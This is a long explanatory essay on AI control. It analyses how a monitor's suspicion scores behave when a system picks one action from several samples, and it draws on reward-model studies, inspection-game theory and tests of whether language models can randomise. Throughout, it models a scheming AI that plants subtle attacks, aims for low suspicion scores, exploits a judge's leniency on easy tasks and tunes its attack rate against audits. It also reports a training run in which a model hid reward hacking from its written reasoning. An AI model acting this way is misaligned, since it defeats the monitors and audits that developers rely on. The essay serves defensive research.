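Under the theory, a later fall in accuracy comes from wrong answers whose scores vary more than those of correct answers. Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in about 29 million answers, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored every answer, and the researchers simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing n of the 10,000.

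For three combinations of a problem set and a model, they report the average and spread of the scores from six reward models, which gives 18 cases. Correct answers scored higher on average in all 18, and the scores of wrong answers varied more in 16. Both exceptions involved Skywork's 4-billion-parameter reward model. Putting some of these figures into the turnover formula from the previous section shows how widely the point of decline can vary.

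| Reward model and problem set | Mean score, correct / wrong | Variance, correct / wrong | Turnover point n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, GSM8K | −2.8 / −4.0 | 0.49 / 1.4 | about 22 |
| Skywork 8B, GSM8K | 6.4 / 2.5 | 2.2 / 7.5 | about 125 |
| Skywork 8B, MATH | 8.3 / 4.7 | 7.1 / 12 | about 25,000 |
| Skywork 4B, MATH | 17 / 11 | 35 / 22 | none |

These numbers are rough because they pool scores from different problems and assume normal distributions. Their order is plausible, though, because Yano and colleagues saw accuracy decline particularly often with RAMO.

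They also compared scores within each pair. On 71% of pairs, correct answers had the higher average score and wrong answers had the wider spread. If the scores followed bell curves, accuracy on these pairs would rise at first and then fall as more samples were drawn. Yet for the four reward models with full figures in the appendix, accuracy across all pairs kept rising up to 8,192 samples. One reason is that the fall can start far beyond any realistic number of samples. Another may be that many of the distributions have a long tail of very low scores. Much of the extra spread among wrong answers then comes from obviously bad ones, which best-of-n never selects.

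The same could happen with a monitor. If a model's attacks range from blatant to moderately suspicious, their scores vary a lot, but none looks less suspicious than an honest action. A developer who measures only the mean and the spread would wrongly expect some of these attacks to be selected. The spread would also barely reflect the one perfectly hidden attack in a thousand from the earlier example, so the developer has to look at the lowest suspicion scores.

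Rising overall accuracy can also conceal falling accuracy on some of the problems.

| Reward model | All pairs, n = 32 | All pairs, n = 8,192 | Pairs with a decline, n = 32 | Pairs with a decline, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

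Yano and colleagues singled out the pairs on which accuracy fell, so the fall itself is no surprise. But nobody could have guessed from the overall figures that such pairs existed. A developer who tracks the average attack rate as the pool grows could likewise see steady improvement, even while the rule executes attacks almost every time on certain kinds of step.

### Good overall scores, poor choices within a prompt

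In Iyengar's software data, there was only a small gap between a scorer's overall performance and its ability to rank answers to the same task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a large gap. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from similar models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

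The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Choosing the response the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

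Ties made selection worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two responses was better, ties fell from 60% to 4% of comparisons, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. The test set included some very easy pairs, which raised these figures. With four responses and a strict limit on cost, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

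Ties are a fairly safe way for the lowest-score rule to fail. If every sample gets the same score, the developer pays for extra samples without any benefit, but the rule doesn't favour subtle attacks.

Landesberg also ran a pilot in which all four responses came from one model, rather than from different models or settings. The overall correlation was 0.70, much higher than in the main study, but selection captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot covered just 24 prompts, so the exact figure means little. Still, its setup is closer to that of a monitor ranking samples from a single untrusted model, and it gives no reason to expect better results there.

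The choice of test cases can make a judge look much better than it is. When the comparison included a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured improvement from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Testing a monitor only on crude attacks would mislead in the same way, because the success of executing the least suspicious action depends on how the monitor ranks subtle attacks against honest actions.

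Better judges help: on a shared sample of 500 prompts, the captured improvement ranged from 19% with Llama-3.3-70B to 69% with GPT-5.2. But a scorer that works well on one kind of task may not work well on another. Iyengar examined Weaver, which combines the scores of many judges and reward models into one. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy, depending on the number of answers, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, picking by Weaver score gave only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for choosing among answers that had passed a single judge call. A monitor that ranks database commands well may rank changes to network settings badly, so a developer would need to test it on both.

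### Mistakes by stronger models

Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, at least with fixed tests. This matters because developers replace their models with stronger ones every few months. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, each with a few tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to catch errors the originals miss. Among 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose almost perfectly in line with the model's ability. It was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Ten models showed the same pattern on MBPP, another set of programming problems.

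A likely explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, which a short list of tests covers, while a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases that the same tests leave out.

Scorers that give a number behave differently. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. When both versions had the same fixed threshold, the larger version's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each version, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to the larger version's answers, right or wrong, and the separate thresholds removed that advantage.

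If a new model's actions all score 10 points lower for suspicion than the old model's, an alarm set at 60 misses attacks that it used to catch. The same shift doesn't affect the lowest-score rule, which compares only samples from the same model. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to write better tests instead.

This encouraging result has limits. Recalibration requires outputs known to be correct, and with a scheming model, a developer may not be sure which actions are honest. The comparison also used only one threshold, set so that 90% of correct answers pass. Selection from large pools depends on the extreme end of the scale, where the larger model's mistakes might still have an advantage. A scheming model that becomes more capable could also make its attacks look more innocent without changing how its honest actions look, and adjusting the threshold would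 not fix that.

### Selecting once and training repeatedly

Using a score to choose among samples leaves the model unchanged, while training on the score changes the model so that outputs with good scores become more common. An imperfect scorer affects these two uses differently.

Hou used the same degraded graders for both selection and training. In the training experiments, the small model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. With a perfect grader, accuracy on new questions rose from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, it reached 42.1% in one run and 45.9% in another, so the flips did little harm to training, although they had eliminated 43% of the possible gain from selection.

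Random mistakes average out in training because each update uses many answers. If 10% of verdicts are flipped, a correct answer scores 0.9 points on average and a wrong one 0.1. The procedure rescales scores within each group, so the smaller gap barely weakens the training. Selection doesn't average out mistakes this way, so a single mistaken verdict in an answer's favor can decide which answer the system returns.

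A grader's systematic mistakes don't average out. When the grader checked only the layout, the model learned to produce the right layout in 97% of its answers, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% and 22.5% in two runs. The exact percentages are uncertain because the model had only one billion parameters and each grader was tested in only one or two runs, but the difference between random and systematic mistakes is large.

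*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, describes a similar result from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its solutions. Google looked for reward hacking, which here means shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task properly. According to the report's figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

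Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the suspicious features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

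One-off selection can't have this effect by itself because it doesn't change the model. Under the lowest-score rule, the model produces the same mixture of honest actions, crude attacks and subtle attacks on its thousandth step as on its first, although the system may execute subtle attacks more often.

That changes if the developer later trains the model on the actions the system executed. When a model attacks half the time and the system uses Monitor A to choose from four samples, the system executes attacks on 21.2% of steps and subtle attacks on 11.7%. If the model learns to imitate the executed actions exactly, these become its new rates for a single sample. Selecting from four samples again then results in attacks on 14.3% of steps, nearly all of them subtle. The total number of attacks falls, but an alarm that responds to middle and high scores would hardly ever sound.

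In this example, training only changes how often the model produces actions it could already produce. Dorner and colleagues prove something similar for an idealised kind of training against a pass-or-fail score. In the limit, the trained model gives the same mixture of answers as sampling from the original model until one passes. In practice, training can also make very rare attacks common. A pool of four samples would almost never contain an attack that the original model writes once in a million samples, but many rounds of training could make it routine if the monitor reliably gave it a low score. A developer who uses the lowest-score rule therefore has good reason to keep suspicion scores, and the actions selected with them, out of the training data.

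### From accidental errors to deliberate attacks

The wrong answers in these experiments were mistakes, so they are most informative about attacks that can look exactly like mistakes. A deliberate flaw in a program can consist of the same lines as an accidental one, and a test or monitor given only the code would treat the two identically. If the original HumanEval tests accept 31% of GPT-4o's accidentally wrong programs, they would also accept deliberate copies of that 31%. A capable attacker could submit only such copies and pass every time, so for these attacks the measured failure rates are better read as a rough minimum.

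Other attacks require a visible action. To steal a database, an agent has to send data somewhere, and a monitor may detect an unfamiliar address far more reliably than a judge detects an algebra mistake. The failure rates from mathematics problems could be much too high for these attacks. Accidental errors therefore don't provide a general lower or upper bound on how often deliberate attacks succeed.

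Accidental mistakes also usually occur on hard problems, whereas a scheming model could attack on any step. Iyengar found that a language model checking software repairs was more lenient on easy issues. Accidental errors are rare on easy issues, so this leniency does little harm in ordinary use and has little effect on average results. A scheming model could exploit it by solving the hard problems honestly and planting flaws in the easy ones.

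Accidental errors get the best scores only by chance. The wrong answer that ranked first out of 1,000 in the laundry problem was a slip in a response that happened to look thorough. A model that knows which actions a monitor scores as least suspicious could aim for such scores in every attack, which would raise the low-end ratio λ far above what a test on ordinary mistakes would show. Even without that knowledge, it could avoid crude attacks, since it can often judge for itself what looks suspicious. Accidental errors still reveal some of the monitor's blind spots, which a developer can fix before an attacker finds them.

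Finally, the rule's results depend heavily on how often a scheming model would choose to attack, which cannot be estimated from error rates on mathematics problems.

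## Game theory and laboratory games on how often to attack

Because a scheming model may choose its attack rate p, a developer has to check a safety measure against the whole range of p.

### Why no attack rate is safe for either side

The attack rate affects both how often the lowest-score rule executes an attack and how often a pool contains an attack that somebody could find. With Monitor A and four samples per step, the figures are:

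| Attack rate p | Steps on which an attack runs | Steps whose pool contains an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 21.2% | 93.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always attacks defeats the selection, but a competent audit of any pool will find four attacks. At p = 10%, few attacks run, but for each one that does, about 16 pools contain an attack, so most of the evidence is in the discarded samples.

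A low attack rate is still dangerous if a single success does the damage. At 2.2% per step, the chance that at least one attack runs within 100 steps is 89%. The exposure at high rates helps only a developer whose audit is better than the monitor, because an audit with the same blind spots would pass the subtle attacks that the rule selects.

### The inspection game

Game theorists have a standard model for this kind of conflict. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace it to work on arms control during the Cold War, in which one country wanted to break a treaty secretly and the other could carry out only a few inspections. Later versions cover tax audits, smuggling and pollution. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, use a simple version in which two players choose at the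 same time. Each cell gives the inspectee's payoff and then the inspector's.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | gain − penalty, reward − cost | gain, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −cost | 0, 0 |

The penalty is larger than the gain, and the reward for a catch is larger than the cost of an inspection, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee complies, which makes inspecting a waste of money. If the inspector then stops, violating becomes worthwhile again.

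The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and neither can do better by changing their own probabilities. A player will only randomise if both options have the same expected payoff, so each player's probability has to make the other indifferent between their two options.

Suppose the inspectee violates with probability v. An inspection then earns the inspector v × reward − cost on average, and not inspecting earns 0. These are equal when

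v = cost / reward

Now suppose the inspector inspects with probability i. A violation earns the inspectee gain − i × penalty on average, and complying earns 0. These are equal when

i = gain / penalty

In equilibrium, violations occur 5% of the time if an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and a catch raises it by 20. Inspections occur 10% of the time if a violation gains the violator 1 and the penalty is 10.

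Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 cuts inspections from 10% to 1% and leaves violations at 5%. The harsher penalty would deter violations if inspections stayed at 10%, but the inspector responds by inspecting less. Doubling the value of a catch to 40 halves violations to 2.5% and leaves inspections at 10%. According to this theory, a developer would reduce attacks by making audits cheaper or more valuable, while a harsher response to a discovered attack would only let the developer audit less.

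The result depends on the payoffs. In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues analyse, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine makes inspections more worthwhile and reduces violations. Inspections in this version can also miss a violation. In the example above, if an inspection caught a violation only half the time, both rates would double, to 10% for violations and 20% for inspections.

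### Few inspections over many periods

An AI agent takes many steps, and a developer can audit only some of them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee sees each inspection and knows how many are left. The inspector learns of a violation only by inspecting in the same period, and the first detection ends the game.

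In the simplest case, detection carries no penalty beyond ending the game. The inspector's best plan is then to make every possible set of inspection dates equally likely. For ten periods, von Stengel's formulas give these results:

| Inspections in ten periods | Chance that a single planned violation succeeds | Average successes of an inspectee who violates as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.5 |
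| 2 | 80% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.8 |

Going from one inspection to five cuts a frequent violator's successes by more than four fifths, but a single violation still has an even chance of succeeding. Occasional audits therefore defend much better against harm that builds up over many attacks than against harm that one attack can do.

Von Stengel proves that an inspector's best schedule is the same whether the inspectee plans one violation or many, provided that the penalty is proportional to what the violation would have gained. Under that condition, the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations are planned, which is encouraging for a developer who can't observe p.

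### What an inspector gains by committing in advance

So far the inspector has decided in secret. Von Stengel also analyses an inspector who announces an inspection rate and commits to it, for example by letting a roulette wheel decide when to inspect.

Suppose that an inspection costs 1, an uncaught violation costs the inspector 20, and a caught one does no damage. Catching a violation is still worth 20 because it avoids that loss, so the equilibrium rates remain 5% for violations and 10% for inspections. The inspector spends an average of 0.1 per period on inspections and loses 0.9 to uncaught violations, for a total of 1.

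If the inspector instead commits to a rate just above 10%, the inspectee complies because it no longer gains from violating. The total loss drops to about 0.1, although the inspector inspects only slightly more often than before. Without a commitment, this outcome would not be stable, because an inspector who faced full compliance would be tempted to stop inspecting, and the inspectee would know it.

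Commitment also lets the inspector benefit from a larger penalty. With a penalty of 100, the inspector can commit to inspecting just over 1% of the time and lose only about 0.01 per period. Without commitment, the loss stays at 1 whatever the penalty.

These gains exist because uncaught violations harm the inspector. In Rauhut and Junker's payoff table, an uncaught violation does not lower the inspector's payoff, so under full compliance the inspector would only be paying for inspections that never earn a reward. A developer who paid auditors for each attack they caught would put them in the same position.

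In the game with many periods, an inspectee facing a committed inspector complies while inspections remain and violates in every period after the last inspection. Von Stengel suggests extending the game by replacing the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency. For a developer, that would mean auditing each pool with a fixed probability instead of using a monthly quota, which might run out before the month ends.

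### Laboratory tests with people

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz, then half became citizens and half inspectors. In each of 30 periods, a computer formed random groups of two citizens and two inspectors. Each citizen could steal from the other, in which case the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one citizen, and received 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in half the periods and 25 in the other half. Five sessions started with the low penalty and five with the high one.

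| | Predicted, low penalty | Observed, low penalty | Predicted, high penalty | Observed, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 50% | 54–72% | 50% | 33–52% |
| Inspections | 83% | 48–64% | 20% | 31–56% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of the period averages for both orders of play. Inspectors inspected less when the penalty was high, as the theory predicts, but the drop was far less than predicted. Thieves also stole less, although in theory the penalty should not have affected how often they stole. *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game* (Rauhut, 2006), an earlier presentation of the experiment, estimated that the high penalty lowered thefts by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15, compared with theoretical predictions of 0 and 63.

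Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited rationality. They simulated players who learn from experience, and the simulation matched the data best when roughly half of each decision was random noise. They conclude that punishment deters because people are imperfect strategists. Inspectors also had little financial reason to work out the best rate, which may have contributed. According to Rauhut's slides, a point was worth 10 cents to a citizen but only 2 cents to an inspector, so a successful inspection earned 10 cents after costs.

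A second experiment changed the inspectors' incentives instead of the penalty. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), 200 people played a similar game of theft and inspection. In theory, stronger incentives to inspect should reduce thefts and leave inspections unchanged. Thefts fell, but inspections also rose. Both theory and experiment support making inspections more worthwhile. Harsher penalties also worked in the laboratory, but for a reason that the theory leaves out.

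### Can penalties deter in theory as well?

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, argue that they can. Their players occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's behaviour if it earned a higher payoff, rather than calculating an equilibrium. In an infinitely large population, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles, and the average crime rate is still cost / reward, whatever the penalty.

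In a finite population, chance eventually makes one behaviour die out. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime almost always disappeared when the penalty was either very high or barely larger than the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between.

The effect of high penalties comes partly from a modelling choice. The simulation divides every chance of switching by the largest payoff difference in the game, so a huge penalty makes inspectors very slow to change their behaviour. Real inspectors probably wouldn't slow down in this way. Copies of an AI model also don't normally watch one another and imitate whichever does best, so the simulation is weak evidence of how a scheming model would respond to a penalty.

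The exception they found seems more relevant. With very few inspectors, the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start, not on the penalty. If the initial crime rate was below cost / reward, inspectors lost more than they gained by inspecting, so they all soon stopped, and crime then took over. An audit team that finds nothing for its first few months could similarly lose its budget.

### How well the game fits an AI model

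The inspection game assumes that a violation succeeds unless somebody inspects. Under the lowest-score rule, most rare attacks never run, yet an audit of the whole pool would still find them. This changes the audit rate that a developer needs. Suppose again that a successful attack gains the model 1 and a discovered one costs it 10, and that an audit of a pool always finds any attack in it. Attacking stops being worthwhile when the audit rate exceeds

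(gain / penalty) × (share of steps on which an attack runs / share of pools that contain one)

With Monitor A's figures, that is 0.6% for an attack rate of 10%, 2.3% for 50%, and 10% for 100%. A developer who doesn't know p has to plan for the highest of these. If the audits covered only executed actions, the figure would be 10% at every attack rate. Auditing discarded samples therefore makes rare attacks much easier to deter, but doesn't help further against a model that always attacks.

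A thief in the Leipzig game paid a fine and kept playing, but a developer who confirms a single attack can withdraw every copy of the model, which is closer to von Stengel's game. Withdrawal may be a severe penalty for a model with long-term aims. But a model that expects its developer to replace it next month has little to lose, and one successful attack might be worth more to it than everything it would lose. In that case, no audit rate would deter the model, though audits could still catch it.

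The audit rate needed to deter violations depends on the model's payoffs, which the developer doesn't know. The equilibrium violation rate depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards, which a developer can estimate. Auditing too little is much worse for the developer than auditing too much. In the example with an inspection cost of 1 and a loss of 20 per uncaught violation, suppose the model's gain from a violation is really 30% of the penalty and the developer audits 15% of steps. A rational model still gains by violating, so it violates every time, and the developer loses about 17 per step. Auditing 35% of steps would have prevented this at a cost of 0.35 per step.

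For the same reason, a developer shouldn't take the equilibrium rate of 5% as a forecast of p. That rate assumes that the model knows the developer's costs and has reasoned its way to the equilibrium, and current models don't seem to play that way. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, play a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster raised the prize that the matching player could win with one of the two options. In equilibrium, this player should still choose each option half the time, by the same logic that makes penalties irrelevant to violators. After reasoning about the game, all six models moved to the option with the larger prize. At the highest prize, they chose it 95% to 99.7% of the time, compared with 96% for people in an earlier experiment.

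Models that respond so directly to their own payoffs might well be deterred by audits and penalties they know about, as the thieves in Leipzig were. But this is weak evidence about a scheming model, because Foster's models played for imaginary dollars against an anonymous participant, and stronger models may reason more strategically.

### Can language models randomise?

A mixed equilibrium also requires players who can act with a chosen probability. When asked to choose between two options with stated probabilities, a language model usually picks the likelier one, even though the software picks each of its tokens at random. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 45% and "0" otherwise. It answered "1" in 2 of 100 independent attempts. Raising the temperature to its maximum made almost no difference, and seven other models behaved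 similarly.

A model can correctly describe a distribution that it fails to sample from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and it chose the first in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Asked for a fair coin flip, it answered heads 85% of the time. In three families of open models, the versions trained to follow instructions sampled less accurately than the versions without that training.

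Other tests find the same weakness across many models and tasks. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) set 448 tasks that each call for a random draw, and used a lenient statistical test to compare 100 answers per task with the correct distribution. No model passed on more than 40% of the tasks, and most passed on fewer than 20%. The bias can also change with the language of the instructions. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT 5.1 split its coin flips 54 to 46 in Chinese but strongly favoured one side in French and Spanish. An attack rate measured in one setting might similarly not hold in another.

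Reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Foster also gave the six models nine stated probabilities between 1% and 99%. When the two options had unequal probabilities and the models reasoned first, five of the six chose the likelier option at least 99% of the time, and the sixth did so about as often. Seeing their earlier choices made the models' totals more accurate, at least for an even split, but also made the choices too regular. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, made 48 series of ten choices between equally likely options and picked each option exactly five times in every series. Random choices would split evenly only about a quarter of the time. If an agent can see its past actions and spaces its attacks this evenly, a developer who finds a few of them might be able to predict the next one.

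Foster found that with a tool that supplies random numbers, the models' average error fell from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3, about what chance alone would cause in samples of that size. Many AI agents can run code, so a developer can't rely on their difficulty randomizing unaided for protection, although a request for a random number leaves a record that a monitor can read. The models didn't always use the tool when it was optional. In the matching game, Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal but in only 7% when one option had a larger prize.

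Training can also reduce the weakness. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a small model told to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time gave heads a probability of 67.8%. After a few hours of training on a range of distributions, it gave heads a probability of 4.1%. That is still about eight times the target, but developers have ordinary reasons to keep improving this ability, such as simulating survey responses.

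None of these studies involved attacks, and a model's attack rate could also arise without any decision to randomise, because its reasoning differs between samples. Still, the results make it more plausible than the formulas for independent samples imply that a model will attack in all four samples on some steps and in none on others. This would happen if its choice depended almost entirely on its instructions, which are the same for all four samples of a step.

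As in the earlier examples of this pattern, resampling then removes no attacks. The pattern also changes what an audit finds. If the model attacks on half of all steps, only half of the pools contain an attack, compared with 93.8% if samples are independent. When a pool does contain an attack, every sample in it is an attack, so an auditor would need to read only one sample per pool.

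## Choosing at random among acceptable samples

The lowest-score rule uses suspicion scores to rank samples, but a developer can instead use them only to rule samples out. The monitor then accepts every sample that scores at or below a threshold, and the system executes one of them at random. If the monitor accepts none, the system hands the step to a person or to a weaker model that the developers trust.

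### The formula for a random choice

Let s be the chance that the monitor accepts a fresh sample, and let a be the chance that a fresh sample is an attack that the monitor accepts. For independent samples,

chance that an attack runs = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of attacks among accepted samples, which is also the chance that a random pick is an attack, however many samples the monitor accepted. The second factor is the chance that the monitor accepts at least one of the n samples. Iyengar proves the formula for correct answers, and the same argument applies to attacks.

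Random choice therefore depends on the monitor's average precision, the share of honest actions among everything it accepts. As the number of samples grows, the lowest-score rule depends more on precision at the extreme, the share of honest actions among the lowest scores. In the earlier example of one perfectly hidden attack in a thousand, the lowest-score rule almost always ran an attack with Monitor A and 10,000 samples. A random choice among low and middle scores runs an attack on at most 30.8% of steps, with or without the hidden attack, because hiding it further doesn't change how many attacks the monitor accepts.

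Iyengar's proof also shows that picking at random among accepted samples is equivalent to executing the first accepted one. The system can therefore draw samples one at a time and stop once the monitor accepts one. If the model attacks half the time and Monitor A accepts low and middle scores, this takes 1.5 samples on average and at most four. In Iyengar's simulations with programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program matched the success of a fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

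Extra samples therefore don't make the executed actions any safer. With one sample under Monitor A, the system executes an attack on 20% of steps, executes an honest action on 45%, and stops on 35%. With four samples, the figures are 30.3%, 68.2% and 1.5%. Attacks make up 31% of executed actions in both cases, so the benefit of the extra samples is that the system stops less often.

### When each rule is better

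These are the results for a model that attacks in half of its samples, when the monitor accepts low and middle scores.

| | A: attacks run | A: subtle attacks run | B: attacks run | B: subtle attacks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, always executed | 50.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| Lowest score of four | 21.2% | 11.7% | 50.1% | 46.9% |
| Random accepted sample of four | 30.3% | 7.6% | 35.4% | 28.3% |

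Choosing the lowest-scoring sample leads to fewer attacks in total under Monitor A, but choosing at random leads to far fewer under Monitor B. Stopping when all four samples score high explains little of this difference, because if the lowest-score rule also stopped in those cases, its attack rates would fall only to 19.9% under Monitor A and 49.4% under Monitor B.

For large pools, the lowest-score rule's limit depends on the low-end ratio λ. The random rule's limit follows the same formula, but replaces λ with the share of attacks the monitor accepts divided by the share of honest actions it accepts. For Monitor A that ratio is 40/90, or 0.44, which is worse than its λ of 1/6. For Monitor B it is 50/90, or 0.56, which is much better than its λ of 4/3. Taking the lowest score is therefore better if the monitor ranks actions well even among those that look harmless, while a random choice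 is safer if the monitor can only be trusted to recognise crude attacks.

A random choice never runs more subtle attacks than the lowest-score rule, whatever the monitor. Suppose a pool has two low-scoring samples, one of them a subtle attack, and two middle-scoring samples. The lowest-score rule runs that attack half the time, while a random choice among all four runs it a quarter of the time.

Under Monitor A, the better rule also depends on how much damage each kind of attack does. Per 100 steps, choosing at random results in about 4 fewer subtle attacks but 13 more of the other kinds. It is better only if a subtle attack does more than about three times as much damage as any other kind, for example because later checks would catch or reverse most of the others.

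Results with real scorers are also mixed. When a language model scored candidate software repairs, Iyengar found that taking the top score beat every fixed threshold once there were at least two candidates. On the graduate-level science questions, choosing among accepted answers did better than taking the top score. Thresholds also hurt performance when there are few candidates. With one candidate repair per issue, rejecting those that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some correct repairs also scored below 0.5. However, Iyengar counts stopping as a failure, and a developer who fears attacks would often rather stop than take a risk.

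A fixed threshold also needs more upkeep than a ranking, because the developer has to reset it when a new model's scores shift. The developer could reset it so that the monitor accepts 65% of the new model's samples, for example, but the monitor would then accept 65% of samples even from a model that always attacked.

The developer also has to choose at random among the accepted samples. In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues tried a rule that removed every candidate with a predicted safety violation and then took the one with the most predicted progress on the task. The earlier count of missed violations, which rose with the number of candidates, came from this rule. Similarly, a developer who filters out suspicious actions and then runs the most useful-looking one left would favour attacks that look useful.

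### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an earlier method of choosing at random among good options, the quantilizer, in 2015 and developed it in a 2016 paper. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by a score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the same relative weights.

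With q at 10%, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times likelier, and every other action becomes impossible. Because no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to measure. According to MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, no other strategy within this limit scores better.

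Choosing at random among accepted samples approaches a quantilizer as the pool grows, with q equal to the monitor's acceptance rate s. Monitor A accepts 65% of samples from a model that attacks half the time, so no action can become more than 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as likely as before. Subtle attacks can therefore rise from 5% of steps to at most 7.7%.

The lowest-score rule has a similar cap, which is easy to prove. Suppose that a single sample is a particular action x with probability D(x). The system can execute x only if at least one of the n samples is x. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

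chance that x runs ≤ n × D(x)

The proof doesn't use the suspicion scores or assume that samples are independent, so it covers every rule that picks from a pool of n. It also works if x stands for a whole class of actions, such as all attacks. If a model attacks in one sample in 10,000, choosing from a pool of four leads to an attack on at most four steps in 10,000, however badly the monitor performs. The attack rate comes very close to this cap when attacks are rare and always get the lowest score.

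The lowest-score rule with four samples thus has the same cap as a quantilizer with q at 25%, but selects differently. That quantilizer would choose only among low-scoring samples under both monitors. It would run attacks on 14.3% of steps under Monitor A, all of them subtle, and on 57.1% under Monitor B. A small q therefore doesn't make a quantilizer cautious. The protection in the table above came from accepting around two thirds of all samples.

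These caps apply to a single step. If harm adds up over independent steps, they also hold for the total harm. But an attack might need three particular actions in a row, each harmless on its own. With four samples per step, the lowest-score rule could make that sequence up to 4³ = 64 times more likely, while a random choice with a cap of 1.54 could make it less than 4 times more likely. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps is in a similar position.

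*Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey (2019) ran an early practical test in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, using three simple computer games with faulty scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned, and a program trained to maximise the score made the robot lean until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximising program trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

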